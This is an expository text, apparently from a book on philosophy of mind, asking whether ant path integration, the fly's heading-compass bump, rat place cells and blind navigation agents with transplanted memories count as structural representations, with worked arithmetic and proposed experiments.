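Suppose an ant walks 30 metres east from its nest, then 40 metres north, and finds a dead beetle. The ant is now √(30² + 40²) = 50 metres from the nest, which lies 37 degrees west of due south. If the ant estimates this distance and direction correctly, it reaches the nest by running 50 metres on that course.

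To work out its home vector, the desert ant needs the direction and length of each stretch it walks. According to *Path integration in a three-dimensional world* (2020), direction comes mainly from the sun's position and the pattern of polarised light in the sky, though a steady wind can help. The ant measures length mostly by its steps.

It doesn't have to remember its route. As Wehner, Michel and Antonsen (1996), in *Visual Navigation in Insects*, explain, the ant updates the vector as it goes, using only the vector's last value and its own latest movement. Let *r* be the ant's distance from the nest and *φ* the direction from the nest to the ant. If the ant moves a short distance Δ*s* on a course that makes an angle *δ* with *φ*, then

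Δ*r* ≈ Δ*s* cos *δ* and Δ*φ* ≈ (Δ*s* / *r*) sin *δ*,

with Δ*φ* in radians. If the ant at the beetle walks one more metre north, *δ* is 37 degrees. Its distance from the nest grows by 0.8 metres, and its direction from the nest swings by 0.6/50 = 0.012 radians, or about 0.7 degrees. An ant that had reached the beetle by some other route would make the same update.

### Errors in metres

If an experimenter catches the ant at the beetle and releases it 100 metres further east, the ant runs 50 metres in its original direction, which would have taken it home from the beetle. It ends up 100 metres east of the nest and starts searching there. Wehner and colleagues describe real ants doing this when they are displaced.

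Familiar surroundings don't easily override the vector. *Ant Navigation* (2006) describes an experiment in which researchers caught ants halfway home and released them at a spot they had passed on the way out. The ants immediately set off in the direction of their remaining vector. Wehner and colleagues also found that ants ignored the landmarks around their nest unless the vector was close to zero.

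In 2006 a team that included Wehner tested whether ants measure distance by their steps. The ants learned to walk 10 metres along a channel from their nest to a feeder. The team caught them at the feeder, glued pig bristles to some ants' legs as stilts, cut other ants' legs down to stumps, and put each ant in a parallel channel with a piece of food. Ants with normal legs began searching for the nest after a median of 10.2 metres, those on stilts after 15.3 metres and those on stumps after 5.75 metres, with 25 ants in each group.

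An ant on stilts therefore ran past the right place with a third of its run to go. The researchers then returned the ants to the nest and tested them again after they had walked out to the feeder on their altered legs. This time the ants on stilts searched at 10.55 metres and those on stumps at 10.25, so neither injury nor discomfort explains the first result.

The exact size of the overshoot is harder to explain. In a separate group of ants, stilts lengthened the stride by only 14 per cent, from 13.0 to 14.8 millimetres, which would predict a run of about 11.6 metres. The team raised the prediction to 14.25 metres, closer to the observed distance, by assuming that ants on stilts walked faster than normal ants, but the ants actually walked slightly slower. A follow-up study that compared strides at the same stepping rate reported a good fit. The direction of the errors and their disappearance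 in the second test don't depend on this correction.

The errors in these cases seem to have a measurable size. An ant can be wrong about its nest's location by 5 metres or by 100, and an experimenter can choose the distance in advance, whereas the cricket's detector is simply right or wrong about ultrasound. The ant is also working properly when it makes these errors.

Missing a target by a measurable distance isn't enough to make something wrong about where the target is. If a wind-up toy car is set to run 5 metres to a door and someone moves its starting point, it will miss the door by a measurable distance, but nobody would say that the car was wrong about the door. The ant differs from the car because its own outward journey sets the length and direction of its run, while the car's run doesn't depend on where the car has been.

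In the second stilts test, the altered legs still carried the ant further per step, but it stopped in the right place because it had used the same steps on the outward trip. Successful homing depended on a match between how the ant registered distance on the way out and on the way back. Homing got worse when that match was weakened and improved when it was restored, which is close to what Artiga's test for exploitation requires.

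The ant's addition isn't perfect even on normal legs. When Wehner's group made ants walk two segments of a journey through channels and then released them in the open, the ants missed the true direction home by an angle that depended on the turn and on the ratio of the two lengths. In the example with the beetle, the ant would head slightly too far south and cross its own eastward track. Wehner and colleagues think this bias is useful because it makes the ant more likely to reach a route whose landmarks it knows. On ordinary foraging trips, the errors from left and right turns mostly cancel out.

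### A bump that turns with the fly

Researchers infer the ant's vector from where ants run, but in the fruit fly they can watch part of a similar system while it is active. Seelig and Jayaraman (2015), in *Neural dynamics for landmark orientation and angular path integration*, held a fly's head still under a microscope while the fly walked on a floating ball. When the fly tried to turn, it spun the ball, and a computer rotated the scene on a surrounding screen to match. The fly's neurons carried a protein that glows more brightly when a cell is active.

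The fly's compass neurons send branches into the ellipsoid body, a doughnut-shaped structure near the middle of the brain. Seelig and Jayaraman divided it into 16 wedges. At any moment, activity was concentrated in one "bump", which moved around the doughnut as the fly turned. The bump was about 82 degrees wide when the screen showed a single stripe and about 85 degrees wide when it showed a complicated scene, whereas a picture of the scene would have become more complicated. Two identical stripes still produced only one bump, which occasionally switched from one stripe to the other.

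In complete darkness, the bump kept following the fly's turns, with an error that tended to grow over time. When the fly stood still in the dark, the bump sometimes kept its position for more than 30 seconds, which is much better evidence of decoupling than the jellyfish's tenth of a second.

The fly in these experiments never actually turned. If the bump's function is to track the direction the fly faces, then the bump was wrong for most of each experiment, for the same reason that a cricket is wrong about a loudspeaker.

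Two studies from 2017 describe how turning moves the bump. *Angular velocity integration in a fly heading circuit* traces the signal that moves it to a second population of neurons, which carry information about how fast the fly is turning. *A neural circuit architecture for angular integration in Drosophila* identifies cells that push the bump clockwise and others that push it anticlockwise. Without these cells, the compass doesn't track turns properly in the dark, and stimulating them shifts the bump predictably.

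Kim, Rouault and colleagues (2017), in *Ring attractor dynamics in the Drosophila central brain*, moved the bump directly. They made the compass neurons sensitive to light and shone a laser on one part of the ellipsoid body in tethered flies that were beating their wings. A new bump formed there and the old one faded. After they turned the laser off, the new bump stayed for several seconds or drifted slowly away. When they lit two places at once, a strong enough laser at the second always suppressed the bump at the first. They concluded that compass neurons excite their near neighbours and inhibit the rest, which sustains one bump and prevents a second.

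### Layout and connections

A neural compass like the ellipsoid body does not have to be round. *Estimating orientation in natural scenes* (2024) notes that the same neurons form an open arc in locusts and bees, and that mammals' head-direction cells are spread over several brain regions. *Maintaining and updating accurate internal representations of continuous variables* (2024) reports that the joint activity of the mammalian cells still seems to move through a ring-shaped series of states.

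Only the pattern of connections has to form a ring. In the circuit that Kim and colleagues describe, "neighbours" are cells that excite each other, and they needn't lie side by side. If we could swap the positions of two compass neurons while keeping all their connections, the bump would look scrambled under a microscope but the fly would steer as before. Swapping their connections instead would stop the bump from moving smoothly as the fly turned. Artiga's point about the layout of the visual cortex also applies here.

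The basic circuit is also widespread. *A multi-resolution imaging and analysis pipeline for comparative circuit reconstruction in insects* (2026) finds counterparts of the fly's compass neurons in a mantis, a cockroach, a locust, an earwig, a sweat bee and an army ant. This makes it more likely that a desert ant has them too, but it doesn't show how an ant stores distance.

### From heading to steering

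The bump represents a direction only if something uses it. To keep a straight course, a fly can compare the direction it is facing with the direction it wants to go. *Converting an allocentric goal into an egocentric steering signal* (2024) points out that if the brain holds both as compass directions, the difference between them gives a command to turn left or right.

Westeinde, Kellogg and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming a head direction signal into a goal-oriented steering command*, describe three groups of cells that make this comparison. Each receives a copy of the heading signal, rotated so that any two copies are about 120 degrees apart. In a simplified version, let *d* be the angle from the fly's heading to its goal, positive when the goal is to the right, and let each group respond according to how well its rotated copy lines up with the goal signal:

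- right-turning cells: cos(*d* − 60°)
- left-turning cells: cos(*d* + 60°)
- third group: cos(*d* − 180°)

The right-turning response minus the left-turning one is 2 sin 60° sin *d*, or about 1.73 sin *d*. If the goal is 30 degrees to the right, the two responses are 0.87 and 0, so the fly turns right. When the fly is on course, both are 0.5 and it goes straight. They are also equal when the fly faces directly away from its goal, which would leave it heading the wrong way, but the third group responds most strongly there and makes the fly steer more vigorously when it is far off course.

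If this is right, the same bump position leads to a right turn with one goal and a left turn with another. A list that pairs each bump position with its own effect, like Artiga's list for the photoreceptor, would not predict which way the fly turns. The turn depends on the bump's relation to the goal signal, and downstream cells respond to that relation, as DEF3 requires.

The bump's position has no fixed meaning either. Seelig and Jayaraman found that when flies faced a given stripe, the active part of the ring differed between flies, and occasionally between trials with the same fly. *Drosophila maintain a consistent navigational goal angle for days to weeks* (2025) describes flies that kept a preferred direction over long periods, while the experimenters rotated their virtual world by 90 degrees every hour to test whether they would correct for it. If the compass shifts during that time,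 the goal signal has to shift with it for the fly to keep its course.

Kim and colleagues reported that moving the bump did not significantly affect the fly's behaviour. This is only weak evidence that the bump plays no role in behaviour, because the flies were tethered and their bump seldom followed their turns in the dark. A fly with no particular goal also has no reason to react when its compass moves.

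Rayshubskiy, Holtz and colleagues (2025), in *Neural circuit mechanisms for steering control in walking Drosophila*, looked for moments when the bump was steady, which suggested that the fly was holding a course. They had engineered the cells that signal turning to respond to a chemical, and when they puffed it onto those cells, the bump jumped. The fly usually turned soon afterwards, typically in the direction that would bring the bump back by the shortest way. The bump returned to its starting position in 40 per cent of trials. Since the fly had been on course before the puff, the correction took it off course.

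Rayshubskiy and colleagues also used connectomes, which are wiring diagrams made from images of the nervous system, to trace a route from the compass to the legs. A pair of neurons called DNa02, one on each side of the brain, lies two connections beyond the compass neurons. The researchers recorded from both cells at once and found that the fly's turning speed rose steadily with the difference between their firing rates. One of the cells often fired a burst just before the fly made its corrective turn.

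This is good evidence that the fly uses its compass to steer, though the analysis of turns pools 53 trials from only four flies. The puff may still have caused the turn by some route that bypassed the bump. A more telling experiment would rotate the heading and goal signals together by the same amount. If the fly kept going straight, but turned when either signal moved alone, only the relation between the two could explain the difference.

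### Rich operations

Gallistel ranks correspondences from impoverished to rich by what the brain does with them. The numbers on footballers' shirts, an example that Artiga takes from him, are at the impoverished end. We can use them to check whether the player who scored also committed a foul, but we learn nothing about the players by adding two shirt numbers. Path integration is at the rich end, because the brain has to combine its signals arithmetically and the result has to match the animal's actual position.

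A ring of neurons can do this arithmetic. Suppose each cell has a preferred direction, and a movement produces a wave of activity around the ring. The height of the wave gives the length of the movement, and the peak gives its direction. To add two movements, the brain only has to add the waves cell by cell. Here are the two legs of the ant's trip to the beetle:

| Cell's preferred direction | 30 m east | 40 m north | Sum |
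|---|---|---|---|
| East | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| North-east | 21 | 28 | 49 |
| North | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| North-west | −21 | 28 | 7 |
| West | −30 | 0 | −30 |
| South-west | −21 | −28 | −49 |
| South | 0 | −40 | −40 |
| South-east | 21 | −28 | −7 |

The sum is another wave, with a height of 50 and a peak 53 degrees north of east, which is exactly where the beetle lies from the nest. The low point of the wave gives the direction home. (Cells can't fire at negative rates, so a real circuit would measure these values from some resting level.)

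Flies do use waves of this kind. *A vector-based strategy for olfactory navigation in Drosophila* (2026) explains that neurons in a neighbouring structure, the fan-shaped body, combine signals about wind and heading and carry quantities such as the fly's direction of travel as waves across the population. A fly can move sideways, so it needs to keep its direction of travel separate from its heading. The study also reports cells that signal the direction of a scent plume's edge before the fly returns to it.

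Such recordings are evidence that the fly's brain can add vectors, but they don't show that the fly's success depends on adding them correctly. An experimenter could test that by shrinking one of the waves. If the northward wave in the table had a height of 20 instead of 40, the peak of the sum would move from 53 to 34 degrees north of east, and an animal that relied on the sum should be off by 19 degrees.

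Artiga's own example for DEF4 is snapshot matching. In one model, bees compare the stored view with the current one using the average direction of the landmarks. Suppose a feeder has one landmark 10 metres to its north and another 10 metres to its east. From the feeder, arrows of length 1 pointing at the two landmarks average 0.5 east and 0.5 north. From a spot 10 metres south of the feeder, they average 0.35 east and 0.85 north. Subtracting the stored average from the current one gives an arrow that points 0.35 north and 0.15 west, within 23 degrees of the true direction to the feeder. The difference shrinks to zero as the bee approaches the feeder.

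Here the two vehicles are the stored view and the current view, and the relation between them is their difference, which corresponds to the insect's distance from its goal. Experiments with desert ants support the idea that this difference guides the search. Wehner and colleagues trained ants to find their nest at the centre of a triangle of three black cylinders. When the researchers doubled the distances between the cylinders, the ants didn't simply search in the middle of the larger triangle. When they also doubled the cylinders' size, which restored the original view from the centre, the ants did search there, though less precisely. Ants that had learned the scene with one part of the eye were lost when they had to use another part.

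### The case for and against representation

Gallistel considers the ant's home vector a clear case of representation. The brain stores quantities that stand for distances and directions, and it performs operations on them that match relations among distances and directions in the world. The philosopher Michael Rescorla reaches a similar conclusion from scientific practice. The most successful explanations of how such animals navigate refer to estimates of where things are and to the accuracy of those estimates. Rescorla thinks we should take these explanations at face value, without first demanding a theory that explains representation in other terms.

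Burge disagrees about the ant. His *Perception* (2014) distinguishes representation in a psychological sense from weaker notions that amount to information, causation or function. On his view, path integration by itself needs only the weaker ones. The ant's body registers light from the sky and its leg movements, and these registrations evolved to combine in a way that gets the ant home. He sees no perceptual constancy in this process.

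There is evidence of something very like a constancy in desert ants. *Desert ants do not acquire and use a three-dimensional global vector* (2007) reports that ants still home accurately when part of their journey goes over a series of hills. The hills make the walk longer than the straight-line ground distance, which is what matters for getting home, and the ants correct for the difference. Their response to a given ground distance therefore stays stable while the amount of walking needed to cover it varies. *Two distance memories in desert ants* (2018) adds that ants also measure distance from the apparent movement of the ground beneath them. Burge could reply that this is not a perceptual constancy, because the ant never perceives the nest during its run. That seems right, but it is a reason to deny that the home vector is a perception, not a reason to deny that it represents, since memories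 and beliefs can represent things without being perceptions.

Defenders of dynamical and enactive approaches prefer explanations that don't use representations at all. The philosopher Tim van Gelder's example was the governor on a steam engine, whose spinning arms rise as the engine speeds up and close a valve that slows it down. He argued that equations relating the angle of the arms to the engine's speed explain everything the governor does, and that calling the angle a representation of speed adds nothing. The fly's bump could be another example, since equations for cells that excite and inhibit each other explain why it persists and moves. The ant, too, keeps sensing the movement of its legs and the sky throughout its journey.

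But the governor's arms are always in contact with the thing they control, whereas the ant has no contact with its nest and the fly's compass keeps its setting in the dark. The equations for the bump don't explain why a quarter turn of the fly should move the bump a quarter of the way round. That explanation has to mention the direction the fly is facing and what would go wrong if the bump didn't match it. A determined sceptic can still describe this in terms of function, as with the cricket.

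The ant's vector also has more than one use. *The architecture of the desert ant's navigational toolkit* (2008) describes how the running total resets to zero once the ant enters its nest, while the ant keeps a copy of the full vector. Ants can use this copy to return to a feeder, in the opposite direction to the run home. A state that the animal can store and use later for a different journey is hard to treat as just one link in a fixed chain.

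A home vector is less than a metric map, which would record how all the familiar places lie in relation to each other. Wehner and colleagues object to Gallistel's proposal that insects have such a map. They found no evidence that ants or bees combine stored vectors to work out new routes, and thought that vectors, snapshots and learned routes were enough to explain how the insects navigate. They also compared the "representational paradigm" to Ptolemy's epicycles, which described the planets' movements well but hid the simpler truth. Yet their simpler explanation relies on stored snapshots, and they describe the ant's built-in pattern of polarised light as an "internal representation". Their evidence counts against a metric map but not against the home vector.

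### How far and which way

The minimal content of the home vector is that the nest is this far away in this direction. The ant needs more than the order of distances, which was enough for the imaginary animal choosing between two feeding places. An ant that registered only that the second leg of its trip was longer than the first could not work out which way to run.

The content needn't be in metres or compass points. In the second stilts test, every stride was longer than usual and the ants still got home, so the unit doesn't matter as long as it stays the same for the whole trip. Similarly, the ant finds direction using a built-in pattern of polarised light that only roughly matches the real sky, but this causes errors only if the ant sees a different part of the sky on the way back. The content doesn't include height, since the ants that crossed hills needed only the horizontal distance.

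The ant's home vector seems to represent a distance rather than a number of steps. An ant that goes out over hills and comes back over flat ground correctly takes fewer steps on the way home, whereas a bare step count would make it overshoot. If the content were a number of steps, the vector might never be wrong, since even an ant on stilts takes about the right number.

*Uncertainty about nest position influences systematic search strategies in desert ants* (2006) found that ants search more widely after longer trips, which makes sense if their estimates of the nest's position are less reliable after those trips. This doesn't show that the vector includes a margin of error, because an ant could simply search more widely whenever its vector had been long, without a separate record of its uncertainty.

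Whether the content should mention the nest is less obvious, because "the place where this trip began" would predict the same run. "The nest" is preferable because of how the vector resets. When an ant finds its nest 2 metres from where the vector indicated and goes in, the vector returns to zero, whatever its value was before. The nest therefore corrects the vector, and this kind of correction was missing when we asked whether the frog's prey detector represents food.

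## Maps in the rat hippocampus and in an artificial agent that navigates without sight

Desert ants may navigate without a metric map, but rats are more likely to have one. Defenders of structural representation cite the rat's "cognitive map" more than any other example, and Artiga uses it to illustrate DEF5, his strictest definition.

In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) looked for something similar in artificial agents that had learned to find their way through simulated houses without sight, hearing or touch. An agent's whole memory is a list of numbers, so an experimenter can copy it into another agent.

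### Cells for places

In 1971 John O'Keefe and Jonathan Dostrovsky reported that some cells in the rat's hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory, fire mainly when the rat is in a particular area. Neuroscientists call these place cells. Shea reproduces recordings from 32 place cells, made while a rat moved freely around a square box. One fires when the rat is in the top right corner, and another when it is halfway down the left side.

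Together, the cells indicate quite precisely where the rat is. With them, a rat can learn to press a lever whenever the cell for a certain corner is active. But for that, each cell needs only its own link to behaviour, as with the vervets' alarm calls. On this evidence, the hippocampus could be just a large collection of detectors.

The map-like relation among the cells is co-activation, not physical position. Cells for nearby places tend to activate each other, but apart from some small clusters, cells that are neighbours in the brain are no more likely to stand for neighbouring places than two cells picked at random. Shea suggests that the connections behind co-activation could build up by association, since the cells for two places fire in succession when a rat walks from one to the other. If so, a rat in a new box may have cells that respond to places before those cells have any relation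 that corresponds to nearness.

### Sequences before a run

When a rat rests or sleeps, its place cells fire in sequences that match paths through its surroundings, even though its current location no longer drives them. Researchers call a sequence replay if it matches a path the rat has already taken, and preplay if it matches one the rat is about to take. Preplayed paths tend to lead to places where the rat has found food or seen someone put it.

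Shea describes how a rat could use these sequences to choose a short route. Suppose a rat is at S and there is food at T. One route goes through A and B and has three steps, and another goes through C, D, E and F and has five. If activity takes 10 milliseconds to pass from each cell to the next, it reaches the cell for T after 30 milliseconds by the first route and 50 by the second. If some process picks the sequence that finishes first, the rat takes the shorter route. A real brain probably searches many routes in parallel, and in some models the activity spreads outwards from the cell for the food.

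Experimenters have observed place cells, the co-activation of cells for nearby places, and sequences of place-cell firing before a run. Shea thinks the evidence also suggests that rats use these sequences for planning. But he only supposes the last step, that the rat chooses its route by selecting the shortest sequence, and Artiga follows him. A rat might instead choose its route out of habit, and its hippocampus might then run through that route to strengthen the memory. The sequences would then match the rat's path perfectly without having helped the rat choose it.

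To find out, an experimenter could slow the link between the cells for A and B until the shorter route's sequence took 60 milliseconds, without changing how each cell responds to its own place. If the rat then took the longer route, the timing of the sequences must have guided its choice. That would satisfy DEF3, because some process would be responding to a relation between the cells, and the offline use would help to satisfy DEF5. If the rat kept taking the shorter route, the sequences probably didn't determine its choice.

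Co-activation, like any relation, corresponds to many things besides nearness. Shea argues that the cells would still represent distances even if co-activation matched differences in light intensity across the box more closely than it matched distances. Finding food reinforced the rat's habit of going to T, and distances directly explain how the rat gets there efficiently. Light could explain this only through its correlation with places.

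Shea's account also implies that a cell can represent a place it has never responded to. A new cell with the right connections to the others in the network would represent a location, as an unlabelled dot on a map does. It would get its content from those connections, which a detector could not do.

The minimal content of the rat's map has to include at least a rough measure of how far apart neighbouring places are, because the rat compares routes and two long steps can add up to more than three short ones. The unit doesn't matter, as it didn't for the ant. The distance may be walking distance rather than straight-line distance. If cells become linked because the rat visits their places in succession, the cells for two spots on opposite sides of a thin wall should be only weakly linked, even if the spots are a few centimetres apart. Recordings from cells on either side of such a wall would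 show whether the content is "B is close to A" or "B is a short walk from A".

### Whether the similarity matters

In *Structural representations*, Gładziejewski and Miłkowski describe similarity as a "fuel of success" and argue that it is causally relevant to what an animal achieves. They understand causal relevance in terms of interventions, as does Artiga's test. The match between the rat's map and the maze is causally relevant if changing that match would change how quickly the rat gets to the food.

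An experimenter could reduce the match between the rat's map and the maze by altering the links between the rat's cells or by putting up a wall between A and B overnight. The wall alone would be a poor test, because a rat that turned left out of habit would also run into it. Altering the links is better, but it might show only that the links matter, not that their similarity to the maze does. To test the similarity, the experimenter could alter the links and then rebuild the maze to match them. If the rat did badly after the first change and recovered after the second, then the fit between the links and the maze was what mattered. The ants on stilts recovered in much the same way in their second test.

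Lee and Calder (2023), in *The many problems with S-representation (and how to solve them)*, take the rat's hippocampal map as their main example of a structural representation. They think it meets all four of the conditions that Facchin's smoke alarm was designed to meet. Firing rates and the strength of the connections between cells match distances, and the rat uses this match to find its way and to plan a route before it sets out. The rat can also detect when the map fits its surroundings badly and update it. On their view, anything that meets all four conditions is a representation, but there may be other ways to represent.

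Lee and Calder offer several replies to the smoke alarm example. Perhaps the alarm fails a fifth condition, though they admit that nobody has proposed one. Perhaps its correspondence is too weak or too simple, and representation comes in degrees. Or perhaps we should accept that the alarm represents something. They think this would be harmless, because Facchin had to add several parts to an ordinary detector to make it qualify, so most detectors still wouldn't.

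If Lee and Calder rely on the second reply, they are close to conceding Artiga's main point. Artiga accepts that similarity can help cause success, but doubts that it makes the rat's map a representation. The cricket's detector also has a structural correspondence that helps it work, at least in the weak sense of DEF1, yet hardly anyone thinks it is a clear case of representation. The rat's map is also used offline, and we have a separate reason to connect offline use with representation, since an animal that plans a route has to deal with places where it isn't. Artiga concludes that offline use probably explains why the map is such a clear case. Richness and sensitivity to relations may also explain it, but the correspondence probably doesn't.

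Artiga's second challenge is that these features may not belong in one category, since scientific categories are usually most useful when they group properties that tend to occur together. A plant's circadian clock runs offline but performs no rich operations. Binding by synchrony, if it happens, depends on a relation between cells but doesn't involve rich operations either. Artiga compares DEF5 with the word "innate", which the philosopher Paul Griffiths criticised for conflating several ideas that need not apply to the same trait.

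The first argument is too hasty. A car differs from a wheelbarrow in having an engine, but it still needs its wheels. Likewise, the rat's offline sequences are useful because they pass through places in an order that the rat could walk. If we scrambled the links, the cells could still fire offline, but the rat could no longer plan with them. Without the right relations, a system used offline is more like the mallow's clock than a map.

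The second argument is harder to answer. A combination of features distinguishes the rat's map, and its defenders haven't shown that these features tend to occur together. Until they show this, testing for each feature separately is safer than asking whether something is a structural representation.

### Several correspondences at once

In *Meaning from matching*, Mamak and Miłkowski (2025) propose that a representing system uses several correspondences at once, sometimes over the same vehicles, and checks them against each other. They think it is a mistake to look for a single correspondence. They contrast such a system with a typewriter, which responds to keystrokes but not to whether the typed sentence is true. On their account, a representational mechanism must refer to a target, identify some of the target's characteristics and evaluate its information about the target. It can evaluate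 that information by looking for inconsistencies between sources.

Their definition of correspondence builds on work by Jon Barwise and Jerry Seligman. A classification consists of some particular items (tokens), some types, and a relation that says which items belong to which types. Let *A* and *B* be two classifications. A perfect match between them consists of a function *f*∧ from the types of *A* to the types of *B*, and a function *f*∨ from the items of *B* back to the items of *A*, such that for every type *a* in *A* and every item *b* in *B*,

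*f*∨(*b*) is of type *a* if and only if *b* is of type *f*∧(*a*).

For place cells, let the items of *A* be bursts of activity and the items of *B* be the rat's visits to places. The function *f*∨ maps each visit to the burst that accompanied it, and *f*∧ maps the type "burst from cell 7" to the type "visit to the corner". The condition then requires the burst to come from cell 7 on every visit to the corner and on no other visit.

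Real cells are less reliable, so Mamak and Miłkowski also define a weaker correspondence, in which items can belong to types to some degree and the condition has to hold for only some items and types. One match is enough to satisfy this definition, so whether a correspondence exists matters much less than how closely the two sides match and what the system does with the match.

The proposal suggests how a rat might detect an error in its own map. The current firing of its place cells corresponds to where the rat is, and the links between the cells correspond to which places are close together. Suppose the rat leaves A and the links lead it to expect B, but the cell for F fires instead. At least one of the two correspondences must have failed, and the rat could use the conflict to revise its map. But this doesn't distinguish maps from alarms, because Facchin's improved smoke alarm also checks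 one source against another.

### Learning to cross a house blind

Wijmans and colleagues trained their agents in virtual copies of 483 real buildings. Each agent was a cylinder 1.5 metres tall that could move forward 25 centimetres, turn 10 degrees left or right, or stop. At the start of a trip, it received the coordinates of a goal relative to its starting point, such as 5 metres north and 2 metres west. A sensor then gave the agent its exact position and heading at every step. So, unlike the ant, the agent did not need path integration, but it could not sense walls and received no direct signal when it hit one.

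Each agent's memory was a recurrent neural network, which combines each new input with a record of the earlier ones. The record consisted of 3,072 numbers and started empty on every trip. Nothing in the network's design was specifically spatial.

Training rewarded the agent with 2.5 points for stopping within 20 centimetres of the goal. For every other step, the reward was

(reduction in walking distance to the goal, in metres) − 0.001.

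An agent earned 0.249 points for a full step along the shortest route to the goal and lost 0.001 points for a step into a wall. The researchers never rewarded an agent for drawing or storing a map. But the reward depended on walking distance, the length of the shortest path around the walls, so the simulator used the true layout of each building to calculate it. Training lasted about 2 billion steps.

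The researchers then tested the agents on 1,008 trips in 18 new buildings, without any reward. They measured efficiency by dividing the length of the shortest path by the length of the agent's path, and counted failed trips as zero. They compared the agents with a depth-camera agent that other researchers had trained on a larger set of buildings, and with a simple program that heads for the goal and follows any wall it hits. They helped this program by telling it which way to turn at each wall.

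| Agent | Trips that reached the goal | Average efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Blind agent | 95.1% | 62.9% |
| Wall-following program with help | 100% | 46.0% |
| Agent with depth camera | 94.0% | 83.0% |

The blind agents also spent most of their time near walls, which makes sense if they could find an opening only by feeling along a wall. An agent trained instead in a single building with fixed coordinates learned the shortest paths there and did not follow walls, but it failed on every trip in a new building.

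An agent that could use only its latest input almost never reached the goal, and performance improved with longer memory, up to about 1,000 steps, or 89 metres of travel. The agents had also learned to detect collisions, presumably from forward moves that had not changed their position in the usual way. A probe, a small model trained to read a chosen property from a network's activity, used the memory to predict with 98 per cent accuracy whether the last move had caused a collision. Its accuracy was still 96 per cent when it used only ten of the memory's 3,072 numbers.

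### A memory in a second agent

The memory transplant follows an experiment that Emil Menzel published in 1973. An experimenter carried a chimpanzee around an enclosure and showed it where food was hidden. Once released to collect the food, the chimpanzee took shortcuts instead of retracing the route.

Wijmans and colleagues had an agent navigate from a start to a goal. They then copied its final memory into a second agent of the same design and gave it the same start and goal. The second agent's paths were 85.0 per cent efficient, compared with 62.9 per cent for the first agent's.

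This comparison overstates the effect of the transplant. The researchers had trained the second agents separately, on trips that began with transplanted memories, and the tests left out the 5 per cent of trips on which the first agent had failed. A fairer comparison is with second agents trained and tested in the same way but with empty memories. Agents with transplanted memories scored 13 points higher than these on efficiency and 4 points higher on success. Memories from an untrained network moved along the same paths were no better than empty ones, so the benefit came from what the first agent had learned to store.

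Much of the gain came from skipping detours. The researchers marked by hand the excursions in which the first agents had gone out and come back in a rough loop. In a sample of 216 trips, 62 per cent included at least one excursion, and the excursions averaged 8 metres. Agents with transplanted memories skipped far more of them than agents with empty memories. The agents with transplanted memories did equally well when they had to go from the goal back to the start.

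They also crossed parts of the floor the first agent had never touched, such as the diagonal of a room where it had followed two sides. On trips where the first agent had been inefficient, the second agent was on average 32 centimetres from the nearest point on the first agent's path, and 55 centimetres on the way back. These distances are only one or two steps, and an agent with an empty memory would also stray from the old path.

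The researchers also tried to read a floor plan from the first agent's memory. They trained another network, a decoder, to turn memories into plans of the area within 2.5 metres of the agent's path, and tested it on new buildings. Each plan's score was the area it shared with the true plan divided by the total area the two covered. The average was 32.5 per cent for trained agents and 12.5 per cent for untrained ones. When an agent had walked beside one wall, the decoder often drew a second wall parallel to it, as in a corridor. The agent may never have touched the second wall, but the decoder had seen many corridors in training. Wijmans and colleagues point out that predicting unvisited areas takes knowledge of how houses are laid out as well as the agent's memory, so some of the map may have come from the decoder.

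The paper won one of four outstanding paper awards at a leading machine-learning conference. Wijmans told Georgia Tech (2023) that the result showed the hypothesis was true, "or at the very least along the right direction".

### Which conditions the agent meets

The transplant is good evidence that the memory guides action, because the agent's path changed when the researchers changed the memory. Few animal experiments can test this so directly. But the researchers replaced the whole memory at once, so the result doesn't show whether any relations within it matter, or which ones.

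Suppose the first agent explored a dead end, came back, and then found a doorway 6 metres north and 4 metres east of its starting point. If its memory kept only the doorway's coordinates, a second agent using that memory could skip the dead end, cut across open floor to the doorway, continue to the goal, and manage the return trip just as well. It would have to compare the doorway's position with its own, much as the fly compares its heading with its goal, so it would be using relations. But a memory of one doorway is more like the ant's home vector than like a map of the house.

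Some evidence supports this modest reading. When Wijmans and colleagues trained decoders to recover the agent's past positions from its memory, the decoders did worse on positions from excursions, which suggests that the agent forgets places that don't help it to reach the goal. A useful test would be to send the second agent between two rooms that the first had passed through, neither of which was its start or goal. If the transplanted memory helped there too, it would have to include how those rooms are connected. Wijmans and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not show a cognitive map in O'Keefe's demanding sense, which requires an animal to be able to reach a goal from any starting point.

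Artiga's test would require a smaller change. An experimenter could alter a memory so that the decoded plan showed the doorway a metre to the left, with everything else the same, and then see whether the second agent walked into the wall at that point. If it did, this would show that the agent used the doorway's position relative to its surroundings, and it would be a clear case of the agent being wrong.

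The agent can make some use of its memory offline. In a further experiment, the researchers trained second agents to navigate without the position sensor, using only a transplanted memory and a record of their last action. These agents often completed trips of up to 5 metres. This is a kind of decoupling, but the researchers found nothing like preplay. A decoder could predict from the memory where an agent would be 10 steps later, but it did no better than chance over long stretches, largely because agents didn't foresee that they would have to turn back. A rat that preplays a whole route before setting out seems to be doing something more.

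It is least certain whether the agent meets the condition on error. The agent registers collisions, but a collision shows only that a move failed. To count as detecting an error in its map, the agent should also revise the map. An experimenter could test this by transplanting one agent's memory into a second agent, closing a doorway that the first had used, and checking whether the decoded plan changed after the second agent bumped into the closed door.

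### Resemblance and the modeller's choices

Rats also have grid cells, which fire at regularly spaced locations in a hexagonal pattern across the floor. In 2018 Andrea Banino and colleagues at DeepMind trained a network to keep track of its position and found units with similar patterns. This looked like evidence that brains and networks develop the same solution because the task requires it.

Rylan Schaeffer, Mikail Khona and Ila Fiete disputed that conclusion in 2022. They trained a large number of networks to track position and found that most learned the task without developing grid-like units. Whether these units appeared depended on the modellers' choices, especially the shape of the artificial place-cell signals that the network had to output. Other researchers replied that theory can explain which choices produce grids and why. Even if they are right, the resemblance alone doesn't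 show that tracking position requires a grid, because the choice of output signal could have produced the grid.

The blind agents are less open to this objection, because the researchers trained them to reach goals rather than to produce place-like signals. Wijmans and colleagues leave the question of whether these agents have grid-like units for later work. But similar caution applies to the decoded maps. When the researchers repeated the decoding with agents that had a depth camera, the average score was 40.1 per cent for trained agents and 42.9 per cent for untrained ones, though the trained agents did better by another measure. So a decoder can extract a partial floor plan even from an untrained network if the network's inputs are rich enough.

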